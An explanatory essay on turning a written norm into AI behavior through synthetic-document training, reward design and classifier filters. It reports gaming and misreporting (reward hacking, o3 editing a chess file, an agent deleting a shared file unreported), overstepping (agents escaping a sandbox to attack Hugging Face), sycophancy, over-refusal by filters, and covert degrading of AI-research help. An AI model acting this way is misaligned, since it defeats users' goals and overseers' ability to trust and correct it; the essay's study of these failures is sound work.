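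An earlier study complicates this account. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Chats taught the claims less effectively than documents when the model was trained to predict only the assistant's words, which is the usual practice. When it was also trained to predict the user's words, chats worked as well as documents. The difference may therefore depend partly on which words the model learns to predict, rather than on a habit of fabrication.

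Slocum and colleagues also changed how varied the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. More variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions about a claim, but it made the model much more likely to use the claim in related tasks. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of paraphrases of the reframing norm might recite the norm perfectly but seldom apply it.

The same study compared training on documents with prompting. A prompted model used the false claim in practical tasks, but often abandoned it when another model argued against it or when told to think from first principles. Models trained on documents usually held on to the claim, unless it contradicted basic knowledge about the world. They also brought up the claim in conversations only distantly related to it, though mixing ordinary web text into the training data made this less common. Training on a norm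 about reframing might have different effects, since the norm isn't a factual claim, but the risk of unwanted reframing is similar.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of their documents would last through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Models first trained on the documents kept their advantage. Some chat environments in this stage also included descriptions of tools the model never needed, and this variety alone made models improve faster on the honeypots.

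The researchers note that their tests cover only some possible failures and that most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Other companies may get different results with other base models and training systems. The researchers can't fully explain why documents work better than chats, or which features of the stories matter. Their methods do not replace good rewards, since a model could still learn to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating.

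### OpenAI's negative result

Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a less encouraging result that built on *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and included synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs face a choice and act well. The models then chose the bad option in 9% of test questions, down from 45%. After models trained with and without the documents received the same later training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 9% with the documents and 34% without them.

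OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. One copy trained on roughly 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well, a second trained on as many tokens about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then learned to reason about math and code, with no safety training.

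On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small. On chat tests, the good and bad stories usually led to similar scores. On tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

Models trained on either kind of story scored at least as high on the chat tests as models trained on no stories. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment may make the topic more prominent to the model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. This could also explain part of Anthropic's result. Ruling it out would require a matching set of documents about an AI that violates the constitution.

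The two companies' results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways:

- Data. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about many AIs. Anthropic combined stories with documents about one named model and its constitution, and had Claude revise and filter them. OpenAI's documents also explained why an AI rejected the alternative, so the mere presence of reasons can't account for the difference. Quantity probably can't either, since Anthropic's sets also exceeded 300 million tokens.
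- Model. OpenAI tested a reasoning model that thought before each answer. Anthropic used its own Sonnet and Haiku models, which had different pretraining.
- Later training. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories. Anthropic followed its documents with chats that included some safety data, and in one experiment with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Documents might give a model a tendency that later training has to reinforce.

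The results also overlap, because when OpenAI ran a version of the blackmail test, the model trained on good stories did better than the other two. OpenAI's experiment therefore doesn't show that documents never help, nor does Anthropic's show that they will help on every test.

Other work at OpenAI shows that good behavior can generalize broadly in its models. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data to reward traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model outperformed one that received only standard data on 44 of 53 separate evaluations. Like principles, the traits were described in writing, but the model practiced them in realistic conversations instead of reading about fictional AIs.

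### Stating a principle and acting on it

A model that can explain a principle may still not follow it. Kutasov and colleagues found a related problem in models trained on the constitution, which gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character and has learned facts about Claude without applying all of them to itself.

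Scores on factual and open-ended questions about the constitution rose together, and the models blackmailed less often. This suggests that the models did more than memorize the text. But the correlation is across models, so it doesn't guarantee that any one model acts on a principle it can state.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the gap between what a model judges right and what it does in the same scenario. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital whose average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on reporting an average under 30. When asked what Dana should do, the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct chose the honest figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the screened scenarios, it took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five, more often than without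 the pressure. The model could reason before judging but had to act immediately, which probably contributed to the gap.

The gap depended on training. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI each trained an assistant from the same Llama 3.1 weights. The study detected the gap in Meta's version but not in the institute's Tulu 3.

Asking the models to think about the stakes before acting brought their actions closer to their judgments, but did not always make those actions kinder. In scenarios where following a written approval rule would harm someone who was not present, deliberation still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B toward following the rule. This is a problem for deliberative alignment, because a model that reasons more carefully about a badly written norm may act on the norm's mistakes more reliably.

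The gap also appears when models use tools. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), 8.6% of 16,822 cases with substantive tool calls combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. The rate was about 50% for Llama 4 Scout, while three newer models made no such calls. Someone who read only the text would count many of these cases as refusals.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model so that its stated rules and its behavior match, by changing either one. When asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, a small Llama model answered that it would refuse, but it then complied with a request to argue for ignoring non-western thinkers. The researchers could reward the model for stating a rule that better predicted its behavior, or for following the rule it had stated. Similarly, when OpenAI's models depart from the Model Spec, OpenAI can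 revise the spec to describe what the models do or train the models to follow it.

Training the stated rules made them much more informative about the model's behavior. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests that its rules implied it would refuse, and after training it refused 92%. Training the behavior instead of the rules cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, although refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Without safeguards, the models often settled on "be safe" as their rule for everything. Almost any response can be consistent with that rule, so even a perfect match between a vague rule and behavior is not very informative. Likewise, a model that claims "I offer perspective when it helps" could satisfy that claim without ever reframing anything.

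### A rule and an explanation of the reframing norm

These experiments suggest how training on "include one reframing cue" might differ from training on an explanation. Nobody has tested this pair, so the following are predictions.

Under deliberative alignment, the model would refer to the bare rule in its reasoning. When a user writes that her partner hit her, the model might recall that every response needs a cue and look for a gentle way to explain his behavior. An explained norm would call for another view only when it would help and the facts leave room for one, and could include the sentence "Do not look for excuses when someone may be in danger." A model that followed this text just as closely would talk about her safety.

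As with the advice dataset, a developer could also use the explanation to write responses to users who want advice about helping someone else. A user could ask, "My friend's manager rewrote her report and now she thinks she's useless. Should I tell her the manager was probably just nervous?" The response would weigh how much the friend knows about the manager and explain why she may need sympathy first. Another user would ask whether to help his sister see things from her violent partner's side, and the response would explain why he shouldn't. In both conversations, the model would practice deciding when another perspective helps, which the bare rule leaves out, without reframing anything for the person who is upset. After drafting these responses, the developer should have a model revise them against the explanation, since that step mattered most for Anthropic's advice data.

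Which reason a developer gives matters as much as whether they give one. A developer might write that people need reframes "because upset people usually misjudge others". In the nervous manager example, this reason supports the same response as the explanation above. But if the manager really did tell the user that she was useless, a model trained on this reason may insist that she misunderstood. A model trained to check whether the facts leave room for another explanation should accept what she heard.

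To test whether the reasons caused any improvement, the developer could train a second model on the same responses, with the reasons replaced by irrelevant sentences of similar length. The developer should then ask both models, in separate conversations, when a reframe would be harmful and what to say to the woman whose partner hit her. If a model answers the first question correctly but excuses the partner in the second, it has learned to state the norm but not to follow it.

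## Rewarding the norm

Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both end with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes its own responses instead of imitating ones the developer chose. The developer's scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits a norm like "include one reframing cue", because recognizing a good cue is usually easier than writing one. But the model learns whatever raises the score, which can include responses the developer would never have put in a training set.

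### From a sentence to a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score used in ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of these signals shape the trained model's behavior.

The simplest signal is a rule that a program can check, such as giving one point to every response that contains the words "another way to look at it". The model would soon put those words in every response, so nobody would seriously use this rule to reward reframing.

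In 2024 OpenAI released a more flexible method, which VentureBeat mentions under the name rule-based rewards. The developer breaks a norm into short statements that are either true or false of a response, and a language model estimates how likely each one is to be true. For a refusal, the statements might be that it contains a brief apology and that it lectures the user. The reward is

R = r + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

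where r is the score from an ordinary preference model, φᵢ is the estimate for statement i, and wᵢ is its weight, which is negative for lecturing. For the reframing norm, the statements could be "offers another explanation" and "blames the user".

Rubric-based rewards, which spread in 2025 and 2026, extend this idea to questions with no single correct answer. A rubric is a checklist with points for each item, and developers often write a separate one for each prompt with a model's help. For the woman whose manager rewrote her report, the rubric could add three points for an explanation that fits a last-minute rewrite, add one for acknowledging that it hurt, and subtract two for claiming to know what the manager thinks. A rubric for the train question would give points for the right time and none for a cue.

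A developer in a hurry may skip the checklist and ask a judge model only whether the response contains a reframing cue. The same response can score well under one of these methods and badly under another, even though they all start from the same sentence.

### How a decent judge teaches a stock phrase

Suppose the judge answers only that question, and the reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The judge detects a fitting cue, worded for the person who wrote in, 85% of the time, because such cues vary a lot and some are easy to miss. But when a response contains "another way to look at it", the judge says yes 99% of the time, whatever follows the phrase.

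Before training, the model gives upset users a fitting cue in 90% of its responses and the stock phrase in the other 10%. Its average reward is

0.9 · 0.85 + 0.1 · 0.99 = 0.864.

Reinforcement learning commonly compares each response's score with the average score for responses to the same message. The stock phrase scores 0.126 above this average and a fitting cue scores 0.014 below it. Training therefore makes fitting cues less likely on average, even though the developer wanted them.

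How far this goes depends on how much the developer lets the model change. A common objective is to maximize

average reward − β · KL(p′ ‖ p),

where p is the model before training, p′ is the model after it, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from p, as in direct preference optimization. At the optimum, each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its expected reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The odds of the stock phrase against a fitting cue therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.14/β).

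| Penalty β | Stock phrase | Fitting cue | Judge says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 86% |
| 0.10 | 31% | 69% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 35% | 94% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1% | 99% |

A developer who watched only the last column would see steady improvement.

The problem is worse for the question about the next train to Leeds, because the judge's question doesn't cover whether the user is upset. Suppose the judge wrongly detects a cue in 2% of plain timetable answers, but detects one 99% of the time when the model adds "Another way to look at it: you have time for a coffee". The gap is now 0.97 instead of 0.14, so the reward favors the phrase most strongly in answers where users least want it. With β at 0.05, a model that originally added the phrase to one train answer in a million would add it to more than 99% of them at the optimum.

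Real training might never reach that optimum, because it can only reward responses the model writes, and the model may never write a one-in-a-million response. But the model already uses the phrase with upset users. Since the same weights produce its answers about trains, the phrase can turn up in those answers too, and the judge will then reward it.

The judge could reward cues only when the user is upset. That removes the direct incentive to use them in other conversations, but the habit can still spread there.

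### Goblins

OpenAI found such a habit in its own models. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later noticed that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

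The system prompt for this personality asked for playful language and, in the parts OpenAI has published, contains no mention of goblins. The cause was a reward for sounding nerdy. When OpenAI compared responses to the same problems, this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. There are many kinds of playful metaphor, just as there are many fitting reframes, and the reward happened to favor one kind.

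OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common with that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks training then amplified the habit, because developers reuse a model's responses as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

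A reward for reframing that applies only when users are upset could similarly lead the model to reframe with other users. If the model's responses were then used to train its successor, the successor might pick up the phrase "another way to look at it" without ever being scored by the original judge.

### Using the same judge only to measure

The judge in the example does much less harm if the developer never trains on its answers. Suppose a prompted model writes 1,000 responses to upset users, 900 with fitting cues and 100 with the stock phrase. On average, the judge marks 765 of the fitting cues and 99 of the stock phrases as good. Its total of 864 good responses is 36 below the true number of 900.

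After training with β at 0.02, the judge rates about 989 of 1,000 responses as good, but only about 8 contain a fitting cue. The judge is no less accurate than before on either kind of response, but training changed the mix by favoring the kind that the judge overrates. The prompted model could not adapt to the judge's mistakes.

The line between measuring and training isn't perfectly sharp. A developer who tries twenty system prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one is also optimizing against the judge, though much more weakly than training would, since there are only twenty options.

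Measures easily become targets. Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 papers on additional measures such as fairness and robustness, and 62 of them also tried to improve the score they measured. Only 48 checked what this did to other scores, and 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the measure. Roth and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act has a similar gap, because it relies on technical standards to establish compliance, with the implicit assumption that adapting a system to meet a standard will not make the system worse overall.

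### Specification gaming

The stock phrase is specification gaming, because it meets the specification but defeats its purpose. When the specification is a reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking. Luz de Araujo gives the example of a traffic system that has to avoid accidents and does so by keeping every light red.

Actual models have found less obvious solutions. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game. In 88% of its runs it hacked the environment instead, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. The models' goal came from an instruction rather than a reward, so moving a norm from the reward to the prompt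 doesn't rule out gaming.

Gaming can also be much simpler than hacking a file. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained models on invariance tests, which require the same output after an irrelevant change, and the models passed by always giving the same answer. One test changes "Hannah is a Christian model" to "Hannah is a Buddhist model" and requires the same sentiment label. Such tests are easy to produce in large numbers because no one has to say which label is correct.

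The models' performance collapsed on the ordinary task and on tests with known correct answers. The researchers fine-tuned the models with a loss function, without reinforcement learning, so the failure comes from optimizing a flawed specification and can occur with either kind of training.

A model with constant output would also pass some of their other tests. One test requires that adding "I used to think" to a statement not make the model more confident in its prediction (p′ ≤ p). A model with the same confidence for every input passes because p′ equals p.

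### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a reward in a widely used product is the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. If a user said her manager "obviously thinks I'm useless", such a model might agree that the manager doesn't respect her and suggest that she resign that night.

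OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the company kept that norm when it changed the rewards. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them.

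Adding a reward signal can reverse which behavior training favors. Suppose the primary signal scores a good reframe 0.8 and simple agreement 0.5, while user ratings score the reframe 0.5 and agreement 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the reframe scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, agreement scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The norm "don't be sycophantic" doesn't specify how much weight a thumbs-up should have, so the person who sets the weights decides whether the model will follow the norm.

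OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. Its automated evaluations of behavior generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' signals were positive. The user test was a weak check on the new reward, because both relied partly on what users liked in the moment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

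### Repairing the model with a prompt

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says it did to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

A new system prompt can reach every ChatGPT conversation within hours, but it doesn't change the weights. If f′ is the sycophantic model, adding an instruction s against flattery turns f′(x) into f′(s, x), and f′ keeps everything it learned from the thumbs-up reward. The rollback replaced f′ with the previous version of the model.

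OpenAI went on to a full rollback, which suggests that it did not trust the prompt to be enough. The prompt was in use for only about a day before the old model began to replace the new one, so the episode can't show how well the prompt would have worked alone. But instructions tend to lose influence over long conversations, and people who confide in a chatbot may talk to it for hours. A prompt also protects only the products that contain it. Another company that builds a counseling app on the same weights writes its own system prompt, so its app would still have the flattery that OpenAI's prompt was meant to correct.

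The goblins are a cleaner example. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but by then GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for anyone who wants "to let the creatures run free", which would work only if the habit were still in the weights.

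A prompt can make a badly rewarded model comply as often as a well-trained one on the messages a developer tests, but the two may differ when the conversation gets long, when someone changes the prompt, or when a later model trains on their responses. A prompt is still the sensible first step for an urgent problem. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would refine both its training techniques and its system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

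### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for AI agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

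| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, the specification was to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent met it by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

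Small differences in the table mean little because each rate is a rough estimate. For example, Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the difference between 4% and 60% is too large to be noise.

These rates measure how often a finished model takes shortcuts on Gray Swan's tasks. They don't measure how often models exploited their rewards during training or how often they use formulaic phrases in conversation, so a model with a rate of 0.8% could still tell every upset user that there is another way to look at it. Gray Swan's separate sycophancy test is closer to the reframing norm, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on that test, where lower is better.

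The rates also depend on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted and 34% if an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work on display, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

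AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The institute used an automated monitor to check each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that all five models cheated, with rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. These figures, from July 2026, concern older models and a different kind of task, so they can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's.

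In the same month, OpenAI agents cheating on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

Learning to cheat can also affect behavior that no one rewarded. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Inoculation prompting is one attempt to prevent this.

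### Better judges and varied rubrics

Defenders of rewards can reply that the stock phrase wins only because the judge is poor, and the arithmetic supports them. If the judge detected fitting cues 98% of the time instead of 85%, the gap would shrink from 0.14 to 0.01. With β at 0.05, training would then raise the stock phrase from 10% of responses to 12%, instead of to 65%. If the judge also learned to reject the stock phrase 70% of the time, the same training would nearly eliminate it. The result depends mostly on which response the judge scores higher, and a judge with good overall accuracy can still get that wrong.

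The other part of the reply is to use varied rubrics. Suppose a second item asks whether the response refers to a detail from the user's message, and the reward is the average of the two items. The stock phrase might score 0.99 and 0.05, for an average of 0.52. A fitting cue might score 0.85 and 0.90, averaging about 0.88, so training would favor it. Training could still produce "Another way to look at your manager rewriting your report is that every setback is an opportunity to grow", which scores well on both items. The developer could add a third item on whether the explanation is plausible given what the user wrote. This would block that shortcut too, if the judge can tell a plausible explanation from an empty one.

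There is some evidence that repairs like these work. Rewriting principles that had led to overreaction and stock phrases seemed to help Bai and colleagues. The models that gamed the invariance tests had a single kind of target, and Luz de Araujo and Roth got much better results on their other tests when they mixed in ordinary task data. Cheating rates also vary widely among models trained with reinforcement learning, so gaming on the scale of Gemini 3.8 Flash is avoidable. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. AISI also thinks that cheating depends largely on the specific training techniques, including alignment training, and not just on capability. But none of these comparisons isolates the judge or the rubric, because the developers changed other things between models.

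The GPT-4o episode is evidence for both sides. The primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, as defenders of better rewards would predict. But the update that made the model more sycophantic also made the reward more varied, by adding a signal. Another rubric item helps only if it penalizes the shortcuts that the existing items allow and has enough weight.

Developers also need a check that is not part of the reward. For GPT-4o, that check was a handful of expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. They were right, despite good results from user tests and automated evaluations. OpenAI has since said it will let such concerns block a launch, even when the test results are good.

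## Enforcing the norm with a classifier

A developer can also leave a finished model unchanged and add a classifier to check its responses. Unlike a judge model used for rewards, the classifier doesn't train the main model. It only sorts responses into acceptable and unacceptable, and the developer still has to decide what to do with the unacceptable ones.

### From a written norm to a filter

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of filters built from written norms. It designed them to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological and similar weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first generation, which they built and used in five steps:

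1. Write two lists. One describes content to block, such as advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. The other describes content to allow, such as high-school chemistry. The researchers call these lists a constitution, but they are separate from *Claude's Constitution*.
2. Generate labeled examples. A model trained only to be helpful writes requests and responses covering the items on both lists. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them.
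3. Train the classifiers. One reads the user's message. Another reads the response as the main model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful.
4. Set the thresholds. The researchers chose the scores that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful flags below fixed limits.
5. Act on a flag. In this system, a high score stops the response, even in the middle of a sentence.

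For the reframing norm, the blocked list could include slogans about setbacks, excuses for a violent partner, and responses that leave an upset user with only the most painful explanation. The allowed list could include specific alternative explanations and plain answers to questions about trains. To write these lists, the developer has to settle many of the questions that "include one reframing cue" leaves open.

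The allowed list also affects how much harmful content the classifier catches. Including examples from it improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, so it misses real attacks.

The same lists and examples can produce different classifiers depending on the starting model. The best classifiers started from a model trained only on general text. Starting from a model already trained to be harmless gave worse results, probably because that training had instilled a different standard of harm. Such a classifier might flag any discussion of explosives when the norm covered only chemical weapons. Similarly, a reframing classifier built from a chatbot could inherit the chatbot's bias toward comforting slogans.

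### Protection, refusals and cost

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. In automated tests, the first-generation filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations on which Sharma and colleagues measured the increase.

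Wrongful flags were much more common near the boundary of the norm. The filter flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test.

Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an earlier prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly every question in a domain. But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The filter that needs less compute and refuses few requests did not go through the same human testing. Anthropic has since said that a bug bounty program on the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak.

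Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor with two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the main model's activations, the internal numbers it produces anyway while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which reads the user's message and the response together. The final score is

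z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

A flag from the probe only triggers a closer check, so the probe can flag too readily without causing refusals. The researchers compared this system with two intermediate designs and a rebuilt version of the first generation.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
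|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for message and response together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The weakness rates come from 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the differences among the last three rows mean little. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt first generation. The saving in compute is clearer, since the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

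### Prohibitions and positive duties

All of these filters enforce prohibitions, and a result from computer security helps explain why filters suit this kind of norm. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy requires that some "bad thing" never happens, meaning that every violation has a point after which nothing can repair it.

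Under the norm "Do not diagnose illnesses", once the model has told a user that she has bipolar disorder, no later sentence can undo the diagnosis. Stopping the response just before that point is therefore the right action for the filter, though it may act too late. Sharma and colleagues found that in 1.17% of attacks, harmful content got out before the filter stopped the response.

A filter can't enforce the norm "include a reframing cue" by stopping a response. A response that has so far offered only sympathy may supply another explanation in its next sentence, and stopping it guarantees that it won't. If the cue had to appear within the first three sentences, the filter could detect a failure after the third, but it still couldn't supply the cue. A norm that requires "one cue" combines a prohibition on more than one with a duty to include at least one.

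The developer could hold back each response until it is complete and release it only if it contains a cue. This changes the duty into a prohibition, "never show an upset user a response without a cue", which a filter can satisfy by blocking every response. Schneider points out that blocking more than necessary never violates such a policy, although it can have serious downsides. Refusing a request for help with a chemical weapon achieves most of what the norm is for, but refusing to answer the woman whose manager rewrote her report does nothing for her.

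*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extended the theory to monitors that can also remove or insert actions. Such a monitor could add a missing cue, but Ligatti, Bauer and Walker note that a monitor may be unable to create what it needs to insert, such as a password. A classifier has the same problem because its output is a score. Something else, such as a prompted model or one trained on examples, must write the cue, so the reframing norm needs a second implementation with its own errors and side effects.

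### A thousand responses

Suppose a model responds to 1,000 upset users. In 900 responses it includes exactly one cue, and in 100 it includes none. The classifier flags 95% of the responses that lack a cue and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That makes 95 correct flags and 45 wrongful ones, so 45 of 140 flags, or 32%, are wrong. In general, the share of wrong flags is

a(1 − m) / (dm + a(1 − m)),

where m is the share of responses that lack a cue, d is the share of those that the classifier catches, and a is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags.

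The share of wrong flags rises as the main model improves. If only 10 responses in 1,000 lacked a cue, the same classifier would make about 10 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so 84% of its flags would be wrong.

A wrongful flag rate of 5% may be realistic for the reframing norm, even though Anthropic's newer filter refuses only 0.05% of traffic. Most of the traffic that filter sees has nothing to do with weapons, whereas every response to an upset user is close to the boundary of the norm. The 26% rate on hard chemistry questions suggests that wrongful flags are more common near a boundary, and even clinically trained raters disagree about what counts as reframing.

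How the developer handles the 140 flagged responses matters a great deal. The table compares refusing to respond, having a second model add a cue, and asking the main model for a new response. The comparison is based on the assumptions that the second model always adds a cue and that each new response has the same 90% chance of containing one.

| Action after a flag | One cue | No cue | Two cues | Refusal |
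|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 855 | 5 | 0 | 140 |
| Add a cue | 950 | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Write a new response | 981 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

With refusals, 855 of the 860 responses that users see comply (over 99%), but fewer users receive a good response than without the filter. The compliance rate therefore depends on whether the developer counts refusals.

Adding a cue gives 95% compliance if the norm means exactly one cue and 99.5% if it means at least one. Ligatti and colleagues require a good monitor to leave output that already follows the policy essentially unchanged. The 45 wrongful rewrites fail this requirement because they add a second cue to responses that already had one. The second model could check for an existing cue first, but it would then be another classifier that makes its own mistakes.

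Writing a new response does best in the table, but the 90% figure is probably too high. If the model left out the cue because of something in the user's message, it may well leave out the cue again.

### What the user receives

A model that has learned the norm well would write the cue as part of its response, and any advice that followed could build on it.

A filter for missing cues can only run on a complete response, so the user would see nothing until the draft had been checked. Rewriting would add to the delay, and the new text might not fit the rest. If the draft contains "She clearly doesn't respect you, so complain to her boss", adding a sentence about the manager's nerves would make the response contradict itself. The second model would have to rewrite the advice too, and the user would then mostly be reading the second model's work.

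A developer can also send a flagged request to another model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. By August, biology requests went to Opus 5 instead. The same flagged biology question could therefore get different answers in June and August only because Anthropic had changed the fallback model.

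Anthropic initially took a less visible approach to requests about developing frontier language models. The model card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), describes limiting Fable 5's effectiveness by changing the prompt, altering the model's activations or fine-tuning a small part of the model, without telling users. Ready objected that a developer who got bad advice couldn't know whether the model was confused or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Within days, Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible and admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

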